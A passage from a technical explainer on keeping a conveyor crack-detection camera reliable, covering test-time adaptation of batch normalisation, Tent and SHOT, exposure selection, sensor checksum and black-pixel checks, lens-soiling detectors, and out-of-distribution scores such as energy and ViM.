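Here *w* is the share given to the new values, and *N* is the weight of the stored values, expressed as a number of pictures. The device uses only the new values when *N* = 0 and only the stored values when *N* is very large.

In the earlier example, dust halved the contrast, which lowered the channel's mean from 2 to 1 and its standard deviation from 1 to 0.5. With *N* = 16 and 48 new pictures, the mixed mean is 1.25 and the mixed standard deviation is 0.66. About 31% of the values are then positive and pass the ReLU, compared with 2.3% under the stored mean and standard deviation and 50% with a clean lens.

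On ImageNet-C, the gain for an ordinary ResNet-50 came quickly:

| Pictures used | Mean corruption error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 39.2% |
| 8 | 65.0% | 48.6% |
| 50,000 | 62.2% | 50.7% |

With a suitable *N*, a single picture was enough to lower the corruption error to 71.4%. Without the stored values, the method needed about eight pictures to match the unadapted network. Schneider and colleagues recommend an *N* between 8 and 128 when fewer than 32 pictures are available. All 25 architectures tested improved, and the gain adds to the gain from better training. For example, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix rose from 48.3% to 59.8%. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) reported a large improvement from the same idea at about the same time.

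Pretraining on a very large dataset can remove the benefit of the update. For one ResNeXt network trained on ImageNet, the update lowered the corruption error by 9.9 points. After pretraining on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures, it lowered the error by 0.1 points, and for a larger pretrained version it raised the error by 1.6 points.

#### What counts as a fair sample

These tests used random images from a thousand classes, all with the same corruption. On the conveyor, 32 consecutive frames cover about one second and show only two brackets, so their average reflects those brackets as much as the lens. Collecting one frame from each of 32 brackets takes 16 seconds but gives a better sample.

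A change in class proportions can distort the updated normalisation statistics even when the lens is clean. Suppose a channel averages 0 for sound brackets and 4 for cracked ones, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class, and half the training pictures showed cracks. The stored mean is 2 and the stored standard deviation is 2.24, so a typical sound bracket gets a normalised value of −0.89 and a typical cracked one gets +0.89. On the belt, only one bracket in a hundred is cracked, so the recomputed mean is 0.04 and the standard deviation is 1.08. A typical sound bracket now gets −0.04, about halfway between the training values for sound and cracked brackets.

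Results on real photographs are mixed. Baek and colleagues tested Schneider and colleagues' method on photographs taken with automatic exposure. ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 39.2% to 34.2% on photographs of a screen but rose from 13.1% to 20.0% on photographs of prints. EfficientNet-B0's accuracy on the same prints fell from 19.9% to 17.5%. Rescaling cannot recover detail lost to overexposure, which may explain some of these losses.

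### Entropy minimisation

Tent, a method from 2020, goes further and retrains part of the network in the field. It has no labels, so it uses the network's uncertainty as a stand-in for its error. The measure is the entropy of the predicted probabilities:

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k$$

Entropy is zero when one class has a probability of 100% and highest when all classes are equally likely. Tent runs a batch of images through the network, using normalisation statistics computed from that batch, and averages the entropy of the predictions. It then adjusts each channel's scale *γ* and shift *β* slightly to lower that average, and repeats the process with the next batch.

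With two classes, the effect on a single picture is easy to work out. Let *z* be the score for "cracked" minus the score for "sound", and *p* the resulting probability of "cracked". Then

$$\frac{dH}{dz}=-z\,p(1-p)$$

Lowering the entropy therefore always moves *z* further from zero. If dust leaves a cracked bracket with a *z* of −0.4, the network wrongly classifies it as sound with 60% confidence, and this picture's contribution to the update raises that confidence. The method helps if most uncertain answers are right, but otherwise it reinforces the errors and removes the low confidence that might have exposed them.

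All pictures share the same scales and shifts, so adapting to many sound brackets also affects the answer for the next cracked one. A network that called every bracket sound with full confidence would reach an entropy of zero, the lowest possible, and would be right 99% of the time. Tent's objective does not prevent this. Each update also starts from the last one, so small errors can build up over a long run. Baek and colleagues warn that such methods can collapse when conditions change quickly.

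#### Tests on small computers

In *BoTTA*, Danilowski, Chatterjee and Ghosh (2025) tested Tent and four other methods under conditions closer to those on an edge device, and measured their memory and processor use on a Raspberry Pi 4B and an NVIDIA Jetson Orin. Most earlier tests let a network adapt to each batch while making predictions on it. The *BoTTA* tests instead had the network adapt to a limited set of images and then stay fixed, which requires less computation but gives lower scores.

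Before adaptation, a small ResNet classified 26.9% of pictures with heavy Gaussian noise correctly. Tent did not improve accuracy with 512 pictures or fewer, but raised it to 46.2% with 8,192. SHOT groups similar pictures, gives each group a provisional label and trains on those labels. It reached 37.1% with 128 pictures and about 74% with 8,192. When Danilowski and colleagues tested SHOT on the same 128 pictures it had adapted to, it scored 45.3%, so testing on the adaptation pictures, as is usual, exaggerates the benefit of adapting to small samples.

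More pictures did not always help. With a vision transformer, a type of network that compares small patches of a picture with each other, SHOT reached 80% after 4,096 pictures but fell to 72% after 8,192. At two brackets a second and one picture per bracket, a camera would take 8,192 pictures in a little over an hour, so these tests don't show what happens over months of continuous adaptation.

The mix of pictures mattered as well:

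- When the store held only two of the ten classes, SHOT still reached 57.4% on all ten. With nine classes it passed 70%, but the store had also grown from 1,920 to 8,640 pictures, which may explain part of the gain. Two equally common classes are also a much easier case than a belt with 99 sound brackets in 100.
- When the store mixed pictures with different corruptions, no method improved accuracy much, and SHOT made it worse than no adaptation. It had apparently grouped pictures by their corruption as well as their content.
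- When three corruptions overlapped in the same picture, SHOT scored 39.1%, against 79.9% with one. Some of that fall must come from the pictures simply being harder.

T3A and SHOT, the two methods with published figures, raised peak memory on the Raspberry Pi by only 5 to 8%. Larger images and batches could need far more. Methods that calculate gradients have to store the intermediate values of every layer they work back through. If a network produces 10 million such values per image, at 4 bytes each, a batch of 64 needs about 2.6 gigabytes. Recomputing normalisation statistics avoids this storage because it uses running totals for each channel instead of gradients.

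### When adaptation hides a failing sensor

An adapted network may keep working as the lens gets dirtier, which can delay needed cleaning. Suppose a crack is 30 grey levels darker than the metal and the noise is 2 levels. A thick film cuts the crack's contrast to 7.5 levels but leaves the noise at 2. Recomputing the normalisation statistics stretches the contrast back by a factor of four, so the crack looks as strong as before inside the network, but the noise is now equivalent to 8 levels. The crack's contrast has fallen from 15 times the noise to less than 4 times. A check that measures only the average strength of the normalised channels will not detect this change.

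The evidence of the dirt is in the correction itself. Schneider and colleagues compared the stored statistics with the new ones using the Wasserstein distance. For a single channel with normally distributed values it is

$$W=\sqrt{(\mu_s-\mu_t)^2+(\sigma_s-\sigma_t)^2}$$

The channel in the dust example has moved by √(1² + 0.5²), or about 1.1. Averaged over the network's layers, this distance tracked the error rate on ImageNet-C, even for networks that had already adapted. It predicted accuracy to within 1 to 2 points for a single known corruption, but predictions based on a different corruption of the same general kind were off by 5 to 15 points. The distance can therefore show that the pictures are getting worse, but it gives only a rough idea of how many cracks the network misses.

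Every time the device adapts, it should record this distance from the statistics stored at installation. If it measures only from the last update, a slow build-up of dust will look like a series of harmless changes. The device should also stop adapting and call for a cleaning once the distance passes a limit the developers set in the bench trial.

Cleaning the lens then causes another shift. If the channel has adapted fully to the dust, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, its normalised values on clean pictures have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, so 84% of them are positive instead of the usual 50%. In tests by Schneider and colleagues, the further a network's statistics had moved, the more errors it made on clean pictures. The technician who wipes the lens should therefore also restore the original network, which the device has to keep in storage.

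### Choosing the camera's settings

Automatic exposure is designed to make pictures look right to people, and the settings it picks can be poor for a network. In Baek and colleagues' photographs of a screen, ResNet-50 classified 32.2% correctly with automatic exposure and 80.1% with the best of the 27 manual settings. The 5-million-parameter EfficientNet-B0 reached 83.8% with its own best setting, while the 632-million-parameter OpenCLIP-h reached 79.1% with automatic exposure. Some of the pictures that worked best were so bright that people had trouble recognizing what they showed.

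The 80.1% is an upper limit rather than a forecast, because the researchers picked the setting after seeing which one scored best on the test pictures. The best setting also depended heavily on the network and the scene. In the later study, Baek and colleagues looked for the setting with the best average across 12 networks and both screens and prints. With that setting, ResNet-50 got only 49.5% of the screen photographs right.

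They therefore developed Lens, which chooses a setting for each scene without labels. The camera photographs the scene with several candidate settings, the network processes every photograph, and Lens keeps the answer that has the highest confidence:

$$\hat s=\arg\max_{s}\ \max_k\ p_k(x_s)$$

where *xₛ* is the photograph taken with setting *s* and *pₖ* is the probability of class *k*.

| ResNet-50 | Automatic exposure | Lens, 27 settings | At least one of the 27 settings right |
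|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | 32.1% | 78.6% | 92.4% |
| Prints | 17.6% | 43.3% | 63.1% |

The last column is not a realistic goal, because with 27 attempts some answers will be right by luck. Replacing confidence with any of four scores designed to detect unfamiliar inputs worked much worse. For ResNet-18 on the screen, accuracy was 47 to 53% with those scores and 73.8% with confidence.

Taking all 27 photographs lasted 2.41 seconds, far too long for a moving belt. Six settings picked at random took 0.53 seconds, and the 18 quickest took 0.16. With either subset, ResNet-18 lost almost no accuracy on images shown on the screen, but on prints its accuracy fell from 34.6% to 26.9% with the six random settings and to 25.1% with the 18 quickest, probably because prints need longer exposures. The network also has to process each photograph. Baek and colleagues assume this adds no time because the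 network handles the photographs as one batch, but a small processor that is already busy would need much longer for 18 photographs than for one.

#### Settings for the conveyor

Lens would be risky for the bracket sorter because it relies on the model's confidence. In the earlier dusty-lens example, confidence was higher for a crack that had nearly vanished than for a faint one. Exposure could have the same effect, and Lens would then choose a picture in which glare has erased the crack over one that shows it faintly. Baek and colleagues' tests could not reveal this problem because their 200 classes were equally common.

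A fixed setting is simpler, and it suits the hall because the camera, the network and the product stay the same. The developers can try all the settings on known brackets, choose the one that misses the fewest cracks at an acceptable rate of false alarms, and confirm the choice on other brackets. Better lighting gives them more usable settings. A lamp that quadruples the light allows the exposure to drop from 8 to 2 milliseconds, which reduces the worst smear caused by the vibration described earlier from 2.5 pixels to 0.8.

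Each bracket appears in about 15 frames, so the camera can alternate between a short and a longer exposure if daylight through the door makes one setting inadequate. The sorter should then reject a bracket if either exposure shows a crack, rather than use the more confident prediction. With the illustrative figures used so far, a second exposure that wrongly flags another 0.5% of sound brackets costs about €36 an hour in extra checks. Catching one more cracked bracket an hour would cover that cost.

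## Checking the sensor and the image before the model runs

Even a well-trained network behind a well-set camera will sometimes receive a damaged frame. The computer beside the conveyor can examine each frame first, and its cheapest checks don't involve the picture at all. In rough order of cost:

| Check | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Timer and frame counter | Missing, lost and repeated frames | A bad picture that arrives on time under a new number |
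| Sensor temperature | Heat or cold beyond the tested range | Everything else |
| Checksum | Values that changed between sensor and computer | Values that were already wrong |
| Comparison with the last checksum | Frozen pictures | Anything that still changes |
| Covered pixels | Interference and heat inside the sensor | Dust, blur, glare |
| Brightness and sharpness | Glare, darkness, a covered lens, strong blur | Faint dirt, small covers |
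| Trained dirt detector | Mud, drops and dust, with their position | Some see-through dirt |

### Transmission and timing

To verify a checksum, the computer repeats the sensor's calculation on the values it received and compares the results. The simplest checksum is a sum. For example, the sensor sends the values 170, 140 and 170 with their sum, 480. If interference flips the top bit of the middle value, it arrives as 12, so the computer gets 352 instead of 480 and can discard the frame. Real links use a cyclic redundancy check (CRC), which also catches values that have swapped places. A 32-bit CRC misses random damage about once in 4.3 billion cases.

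*MIPI CSE Adds Functional Safety to Automotive Image Sensor Data Streams* describes a scheme for cars from the MIPI Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for camera connections. The scheme combines a 32-bit CRC with two counters. The frame counter reveals lost or repeated frames, and the message counter reveals a link that has stopped. The scheme also suits factory automation, but a cheap camera may lack it. A reply in the forum thread *TDA3MV identification of captured consecutive frames with having the same CRC* warns that the frame number may always read 0 if the sensor does not implement numbering.

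A frozen picture is probably the worst of these faults for the conveyor. If the camera keeps sending the same frame of a sound bracket, the network will label every bracket as sound, and the frame will pass every brightness or focus check. Noise makes each live frame different. With noise of 2 grey levels, a pixel repeats its value about one time in seven, so a thousand pixels practically never all repeat. Identical checksums on two consecutive frames point to a frozen picture.

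*Improving Functional Safety of Automotive Video Data Transmission and Processing Systems* (2021) reports that checksums over selected regions detect at least 99% of image corruptions, but it gives no such figure for frozen pictures because the detection rate depends on the video and the regions chosen. For example, an overexposed region reads 255 in every frame even when the camera is healthy, so checking it for a freeze would cause false alarms. A region with a clock printed into it keeps changing after the picture behind it has frozen, so the check would miss the freeze.

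Counting the rows and pixels in each frame also takes little computation, and the sensor maker onsemi recommends it in *Evaluating Functional Safety in Automotive Image Sensors* (2018). The count detects the lost rows that make grey metal look purple, unless the receiver pads the frame back to its usual height.

A typical sensor described in onsemi's paper also contains a thermometer. Nobody knows how many cracks the network misses outside the temperature range of the bench trial, and reading the thermometer every few seconds shows whether the sensor has left that range.

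### Pixels that receive no light

A checksum can detect only errors that occur after the sensor has digitized its measurements, and sending a known test frame doesn't solve this problem. According to onsemi, such a frame often bypasses most of the capture circuits, especially the analog ones, which occupy more than half the circuit area of most modern sensors. A checksum also can't verify an analog signal against a stored reference, because one changed bit is enough to change the checksum. Analog Devices' *Utilizing the Cyclic Redundancy Check Block of the ADV7850* explains that the chip's frame checker does not work on analog inputs because conversion introduces errors in the lowest bit.

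Many sensors do contain pixels whose correct reading is known. An opaque shield covers these optically black pixels, which are otherwise the same as the rest, so they should read only noise. The image signal processor uses them to find the black level. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, used them to detect interference. The test compares a black reading *K* with a limit *θ*:

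$$\text{flag if }K>\theta,\qquad \Pr[n>\theta]=\varepsilon$$

Here *n* is the noise of a healthy sensor and *ε* is the false alarm rate the developers accept. Healthy black pixels in the study averaged about 16, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The standard deviation averaged 40 under interference.

On the main sensor, the test on raw readings reached an AUROC of 0.996 and an equal error rate of 0.025. The equal error rate is the error rate at the limit where the detector wrongly flags the same share of healthy frames as it misses of disturbed ones. A limit on the standard deviation of the black pixels did about as well, and Zhang and colleagues tried it on three more sensors:

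| Sensor | Columns of black pixels | AUROC | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OV5647 (main sensor) | 16 | 0.996 | 0.027 |
| IMX219 | 16 | 0.980 | 0.042 |
| IMX708 | 4 | 0.992 | 0.009 |
| IMX378 | 4 | 0.991 | 0.012 |

The calculation took 0.135 milliseconds per frame on a Raspberry Pi, a small fraction of the 33 milliseconds between frames on the conveyor.

For the raw-reading test, Zhang and colleagues report a limit of 21.69 and describe flagging a frame if any reading exceeds it. But the main sensor has 31,104 black pixels. With normally distributed noise of the size they report, one or two of those would exceed the limit in a typical healthy frame, so most healthy frames would be flagged. The limit probably applies to something like the average of a row, and anyone copying the test should be careful about applying it to single readings.

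An equal error rate of 0.027 also means about 2,900 false flags an hour at 30 frames a second. Zhang and colleagues argue that 30 false flags in a row are practically impossible, since 0.027³⁰ is nearly zero. That calculation assumes that errors in successive frames are independent, but a limit set slightly too low for a warm sensor would affect all 30 frames.

The larger obstacle is that most commercial sensors don't give users the readings from their black pixels. Zhang and colleagues covered ordinary pixels with opaque material as a substitute. A buyer who wants this check has to ask the manufacturer for the readings.

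#### How heat shifts the baseline

Black pixels collect dark current like all the others, so heat can raise their readings without any interference. In the study, the healthy baseline hardly changed between 14 and 50 °C, but it could shift much more on a leakier sensor. The Earth-observation imager mentioned earlier would collect about 100 electrons of dark charge in 10 milliseconds at room temperature and 1,900 at 60 °C. At an illustrative 40 electrons per grey level, with readout noise of 12 electrons, the average black reading would rise by 45 levels, and a limit set at room temperature would flag every frame at 60 °C.

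The standard deviation would rise much less, from 0.4 to 1.1 levels, which is a reason to use it for the test, but hot pixels under the shield would add to it. During the bench trial, the developers can record the healthy baseline at each temperature, then adjust the limit using the reading from the sensor's thermometer.

### Brightness and sharpness

Dust and blur leave the black pixels unchanged, so they have to be detected from the picture itself. A histogram counts the pixels at each grey level. A large share at 255 indicates overexposure, and a large share near 0 indicates darkness or a covered lens. On the conveyor, the count should include only the strip where brackets pass, because a lamp reflection elsewhere does no harm.

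Average brightness is a poor sign of dust because automatic exposure restores it. The darkest pixels are a better sign. In the earlier trial, a dusty cover raised a black card's reading from 5 to 64, and the reading would still be about 55 after the camera corrected the exposure. A black patch painted beside the belt would therefore show the haze in every frame.

Another option is to compare each frame with recent good ones. Ma, Yan and Wu (2026), in *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions*, do this with average brightness and the gradient, which is the average difference between neighbouring pixels. Their system reports a covered lens if the gradient falls below 45% of its reference while brightness shifts by a moderate amount, 20 to 45 levels. It has a second rule for sudden jumps in brightness. They simulated faults in short video clips, 80 of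 each kind:

| Share of clips with an alarm | Nothing wrong | Lens covered | View replaced | Harmless change of light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference from a clean frame | 31% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Gradient alone | 5% | 96% | 31% | 5% |
| Combined rules | 4% | 94% | 49% | 10% |

Comparing each frame with a clean one catches every fault, but it is useless because it also raises an alarm whenever someone switches on a light. The combined rules look much better in this test, but Ma and colleagues simulated faults at strengths close to those the rules were designed for. On 4.5 million frames from two other cameras, the rules flagged 2 to 3% of the bad frames and 4 to 5% of the good ones. Most of the faults in those frames were blur, small covers or a moved camera, which the rules are not meant to detect.

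A trained detector did better, but only on the camera it was trained on. Ma and colleagues retrained the last layer of a ResNet-18 on pictures from one camera, and it found 89% of that camera's bad frames with 4.9% false alarms. On a second camera, every threshold that kept false alarms to 5% or less missed all the bad frames. A ready-made detector from another site therefore needs testing on the installed camera.

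Their rules never update the reference with a frame that raised an alarm, so an object that keeps blocking the camera does not become part of the reference. Dust that builds up slowly could still enter it without raising an alarm, so the conveyor camera also needs its fixed reference from the day of installation.

#### Measuring blur

A common blur measure uses the Laplacian, which compares each pixel with its four neighbours:

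$$L=\text{left}+\text{right}+\text{above}+\text{below}-4\times\text{centre}$$

Blur makes neighbouring pixels more alike, so *L* moves towards zero and its variance over the picture falls. Take a patch of metal eight pixels wide in which every row is the same:

| Patch | One row of pixels | *L* | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp crack | 170, 170, 170, 140, 170, 170, 170, 170 | 0, 0, −30, 60, −30, 0, 0, 0 | 675 |
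| Smeared crack | 170, 170, 160, 160, 160, 170, 170, 170 | 0, −10, 10, 0, 10, −10, 0, 0 | 50 |
| Sound metal | 170 throughout | 0 throughout | 0 |

The undamaged metal is in perfect focus but gets the lowest sharpness score because it has no detail. A minimum score of 100 would catch the smeared crack but would also flag every smooth bracket and every bare stretch of belt.

Random noise raises the score. Noise with a standard deviation of *s* adds 20*s*² to the variance, because the squares of the five weights (1, 1, 1, 1 and −4) sum to 20. If *s* is 6 levels, the noise adds 720, so the smeared crack in a grainy picture scores about 770, which is higher than the sharp crack in a clean one. A hot, noisy camera that is also out of focus could therefore pass the test.

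Measuring sharpness on a fixed target, such as a printed pattern beside the belt at the height of the brackets, reduces both problems. The detail in the target never changes, and the computer can measure the noise in a plain area next to it and subtract it.

### Detectors trained on dirt

Carmakers need to know when to wash a camera, and much of the published work on trained soiling detectors comes from the car-parts supplier Valeo. In *SoilingNet*, Uřičář, Křížek and colleagues (2019) collected 76,448 pictures from cameras on cars. People outlined the dirt and marked it as opaque, or as transparent if some of the scene's colours still showed through. The network labelled tiles of 64 by 64 pixels. It found about 99% of the soiled tiles, but only 59 to 71% of its detections were correct, depending on the camera. It often misclassified motion blur as transparent dirt.

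Yogamani, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *WoodScape*, released the first public soiling dataset, 5,000 pictures from the four wide-angle cameras around a car.

Such a detector needs little computing power. *SoildNet* (Das, 2019), another network from the same year, was designed for a car chip that can do 400 billion multiply-and-add operations a second. It has 87,601 parameters, takes up 478 kilobytes and needs 0.67 billion operations per picture. At 30 pictures a second, that is 5% of the chip's capacity, whereas ResNet-10, a small standard network, would need 24 billion operations per picture and overload the chip. SoildNet recognized 93% of opaque tiles but only 60% of transparent ones. This is a problem when the conveyor camera is looking for a hairline crack, because the camera is most likely to collect a thin film.

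Both networks gave each tile a single label, which hides mixed tiles. Das, Křížek and colleagues (2020), in *TiledSoilingNet*, describe a tile with scores of 47% for clean, 5% for transparent, 13% for semi-transparent and 35% for opaque. The highest score is "clean", so the washer stays off, although the other three add up to 53%. Their network instead estimates the coverage of each class *k*:

$$c_k=\frac{\text{pixels of class }k\text{ in the tile}}{\text{all pixels in the tile}},\qquad \sum_k c_k=1$$

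One study of dirt on car cameras used 105,987 pictures, each divided into 4×4 tiles. Its network estimated coverage with a typical error of about 10 percentage points per class. The part of the network that makes this estimate ran about ten times as fast as one that outlines dirt pixel by pixel, and it shares its first layers with the car's object detector.

When the network assigned each tile a single class, it recognized 99% of soiled tiles as soiled in some way, but it also flagged 9% of clean ones. That averages more than one flagged tile per clean picture, so a single flagged tile should not start the washer. The network often confused clouds and sun glare with opaque dirt.

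These results are old, and newer networks outline dirt more accurately. In *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Beránek, Diviš and Gruber (2025) trained nine of them on the public WoodScape pictures. The best reached 94.0% accuracy, which they compared with 87.4% for TiledSoilingNet. The comparison is weak because Valeo used its full, unpublished dataset for TiledSoilingNet. They also describe TiledSoilingNet's tiles as 4×4 pixels, but the network actually divides the whole picture into a 4×4 grid of tiles, which is a far coarser task.

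Beránek and colleagues' inspection of the data is more useful. The public pictures come in runs of seven or eight frames of the same scene, and the original split put frames from the same run in both the training and test sets, so a network could score well by recognizing the scene. They made a new split that keeps each run together. They also found 685 pictures with plainly wrong labels, 519 with ambiguous labels and about 1,375 with inconsistent labels. They cleaned only the training and validation labels, so even the 94.0% partly measures agreement with faulty test labels.

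*REVIVE* (2026) describes a system that tries to repair a dirty picture before the object detector receives it, and warns against relying on the repair when confidence in it is low. On the conveyor, a repair network would mostly have learned to fill gaps with sound metal, so it could hide a crack.

### Where the dirt is, and whether it comes off

The harm dirt does depends on its position as well as its area. Suppose the brackets cross the middle of the picture from left to right. Mud covering a corner tile blocks a sixteenth of the picture but hides no part of any bracket. A small spot in the middle hides a crack in only a few of the 15 frames that show the bracket. But a thin horizontal streak across the middle hides the same strip of every bracket in every frame, even if it covers less of the picture than the mud. The alarm should therefore depend on how much of a bracket's path is blocked,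 rather than on the total share of dirty tiles.

It is less clear whether the network can be trusted in the clean parts of a dirty picture. Uřičář and colleagues point out that older vision methods worked on one small area at a time, so a system could switch them off only where the lens was dirty. A CNN combines information from the whole picture, and they knew of no study in 2019 of how partial soiling affects it. For the conveyor, the bench trial can test this with dirt placed outside the brackets' path.

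When a detector reports dirt, cleaning the lens and repeating the measurement is a good test of whether it was right. As Das and colleagues note, cleaning can reverse soiling but not bad weather. The conveyor already has compressed air for its reject jet, so a second nozzle could blow on the cover. With fixed exposure, the black patch might then give one of these results:

| Reading before | Reading after | Likely cause |
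|---|---|---|
| 64 | 6 | Loose dust on the cover |
| 64 | 40 | Dust that partly sticks, or two causes at once |
| 64 | 64 | Oil, scratches, stray light, or moisture inside the housing |
| 64 | 80 | The air has spread the dirt or blown in more |

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists water inside the housing as a separate fault from dirt on the window. Water inside the housing can cause short circuits and total failure. Haze that remains after the window is cleaned may be a sign of this water, so it is more urgent than dirt.

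In the car systems, each false alarm wastes warm water from a tank that somebody has to refill, so Das deliberately biased SoildNet towards predicting "clean". *A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction* (2026) describes an alternative that shakes drops off with ultrasonic vibration, but it costs more than €100 per unit, serves only one camera and needs its own electronics. Air is cheaper for the conveyor, where an unnecessary puff costs almost nothing.

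### A good picture can still get a wrong answer

Image-quality limits usually start from what looks bad to a person, which can be a poor guide to the network's errors. A strict brightness limit, for example, would have rejected some of the very bright photographs that worked best in Baek and colleagues' tests.

The opposite error, accepting an image too blurred to show a crack, is more dangerous. Suppose vibration smears the image by three pixels, and the printed target has equal numbers of horizontal and vertical edges. Horizontal and vertical smears then give the same sharpness score, although only the horizontal smear hides a vertical crack. No single limit on that score can separate the two, so the developers would need to measure sharpness separately in each direction and set the limits based on the cracks missed in the bench trial.

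Some errors have nothing to do with image quality. A sharp, well-lit picture of the glove on the belt passes all of these checks.

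## Scoring each input with the model's own outputs and features

The network can only answer "sound" or "cracked", but its internal values may still reflect that the glove looks nothing like a bracket. An OOD score reduces those values to one number, which should show how much the picture differs from the training data. The computer withholds the answer if the score crosses a threshold for unfamiliar pictures.

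### Which pictures to flag

A slightly dusty picture is out-of-distribution, but the network may still label it correctly, and researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag it. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* argues for detecting the shift itself, because a system that starts operating at night will probably perform worse even if every object is familiar. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for detectors, counts a blurry photograph of a dog as in-distribution because the right answer is still "dog". Under that convention, a detector should flag only new classes.

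Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, propose a definition that depends on the deployed network. If *f(x)* is the network's answer and *y* the correct one, the detector should predict

$$z=\begin{cases}+1\ \text{(accept)} & \text{if } f(x)=y\\ -1\ \text{(reject)} & \text{if } f(x)\neq y\end{cases}$$

The three definitions disagree about most of the difficult pictures on the conveyor:

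| Picture | Network's answer | Flag every shift | Flag new classes | Flag errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cracked bracket, clean lens | Sound | No | No | Yes |
| Cracked bracket, some dust | Cracked | Yes | No | No |
| Cracked bracket, thick dust | Sound | Yes | No | Yes |
| Glove | Sound | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Averly and Chao treat the older definitions as special cases of their own. Under one, a detector should flag every shifted picture, which would be right for a network that classifies all ordinary pictures correctly and all shifted ones incorrectly. Under another, it should accept every shifted picture of a known class, which would be right if the network classified all of those pictures correctly as well as the ordinary ones.

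On a set of paintings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet objects, an ordinary ResNet-50 was right 36.2% of the time, and one pretrained with CLIP was right 60.6% of the time. Averly and Chao tried to reject all the renditions by their low confidence, using a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary pictures. The detector still accepted 71.6% of the renditions with the ordinary network and 92.3% with the CLIP-pretrained one. If a detector is supposed to flag every shifted input, the more robust network looks worse, even though it classified many of the extra accepted renditions correctly.

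The model-specific definition has a weakness on the conveyor, where the network is often right by luck. If dust hides every crack and the network labels every bracket as sound, it is right 99 times in 100, and those pictures qualify for acceptance under the definition. A better target for the sorter is whether the network would recognize a cracked bracket under the same conditions, which the bench trial can measure using known brackets.

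### Scores from the outputs

Engineers call the class scores logits before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. The simplest detector uses the largest of those probabilities, the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is the confidence discussed so far:

$$\text{MSP}(x)=\max_k p_k,\qquad E(x)=-\ln\sum_k e^{f_k}$$

The second formula is the energy, another score computed from the logits *f_k*. A lower energy suggests a more familiar picture, and a higher MSP does. Suppose a network has three classes and every picture in this table belongs to the first:

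| Logits | Answer | MSP | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 0) | Right | 0.94 | −4.07 |
| (2, 1, 0) | Right | 0.67 | −2.41 |
| (0, 4, 1) | Wrong | 0.94 | −4.07 |
| (8, 5, 4) | Right | 0.94 | −8.07 |

The second picture is more doubtful than the first on both scores. The model is confidently wrong about the third picture, but the formulas ignore which class each logit belongs to, so the third gets the same scores as the first, and no threshold on either score can accept the first and reject the third.

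The last row shows how the two scores differ. Adding 4 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but lowers the energy by 4. This sensitivity to the overall logit level can help with unfamiliar objects. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) compares a familiar picture with a photograph of a house number. A network's confidence was 1.0 on the first and 0.99 on the second, but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11, which are much easier to tell apart. The overall level may be a distraction when finding errors, though, since adding the same amount to every logit never changes the network's answer.

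### Scores from the features

A network's second-to-last layer outputs a list of numbers called features for each picture, and the last layer computes the logits from them. Several detectors measure how far a new picture's features *h* are from those of the training pictures.

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far the features are from the average features *μ_c* of the nearest class:

$$s(x)=\min_c\,(h-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c)$$

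The covariance matrix *Σ* records how much each feature normally varies and which features vary together. If two independent features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, a deviation of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the score in the first feature and 25 in the second.

A single average describes a class poorly if its pictures form several clusters, such as brackets seen from the front and from the back. The nearest-neighbour score avoids this by storing the features of each training picture. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes the score as the distance from the input's features to the *k*-th nearest stored example. Using the *k*-th instead of the nearest makes the score less dependent on one odd training picture.

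Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, combine features and logits. ViM stands for virtual-logit matching, and it works as follows:

1. Find the directions in which the training features vary most, called the principal space.
2. Remove the part of the new picture's features that lies in that space, and measure the length *r* of what remains, the residual.
3. Multiply *r* by a constant *α* to get a virtual logit for an imaginary "unfamiliar" class. The constant is the average largest logit on training pictures divided by their average residual.
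4. Add this logit to the real ones and apply the softmax function. The probability of the imaginary class is the score.

For ranking pictures, this is equivalent to

$$\text{ViM}(x)=\alpha r-\ln\sum_k e^{f_k}$$

which is the scaled residual plus the energy. Suppose the average largest logit is 4 and the average residual is 2, so *α* is 2. A familiar picture with logits (4, 1, 0) and a residual of 2 scores 4 − 4.07 = −0.07. An unfamiliar object with the same logits but a residual of 5 scores 5.93, so ViM catches an object that MSP and energy would both miss. But the confident wrong answer (0, 4, 1) also scores −0.07 if its residual is 2.

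An ensemble instead runs several separately trained networks on the same picture and averages their probabilities. If one network gives "cracked" 94% and another gives it 6%, the average is 50%, and the disagreement shows that one of them is confidently wrong. If all the networks make the same mistake, which is likely when the crack is no longer visible, the ensemble is just as confident as its members.

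The costs differ widely. For a network with 512 features and two classes, 20,000 stored training pictures and 4 bytes per number, they are roughly:

| Detector | Extra memory | Extra multiplications per picture |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | None | None |
| Energy | None | Almost none |
| ViM, 256 principal directions | 0.5 MB | 0.13 million |
| Mahalanobis | 1 MB | 0.5 million |
| Nearest neighbours | 41 MB | 10 million |
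| Ensemble of five | Four more networks | Four more runs of the network |

The 256 directions follow the rule in *In or Out?* (2023), which keeps half the directions for networks with fewer than 768 features. All of these methods except the ensemble add little computation compared with running the network itself. For example, SoildNet, the small dirt detector described earlier, needs 670 million operations per picture. Nearest neighbours could still need too much memory for a very small device, especially with a larger training set.

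### The test with real camera settings

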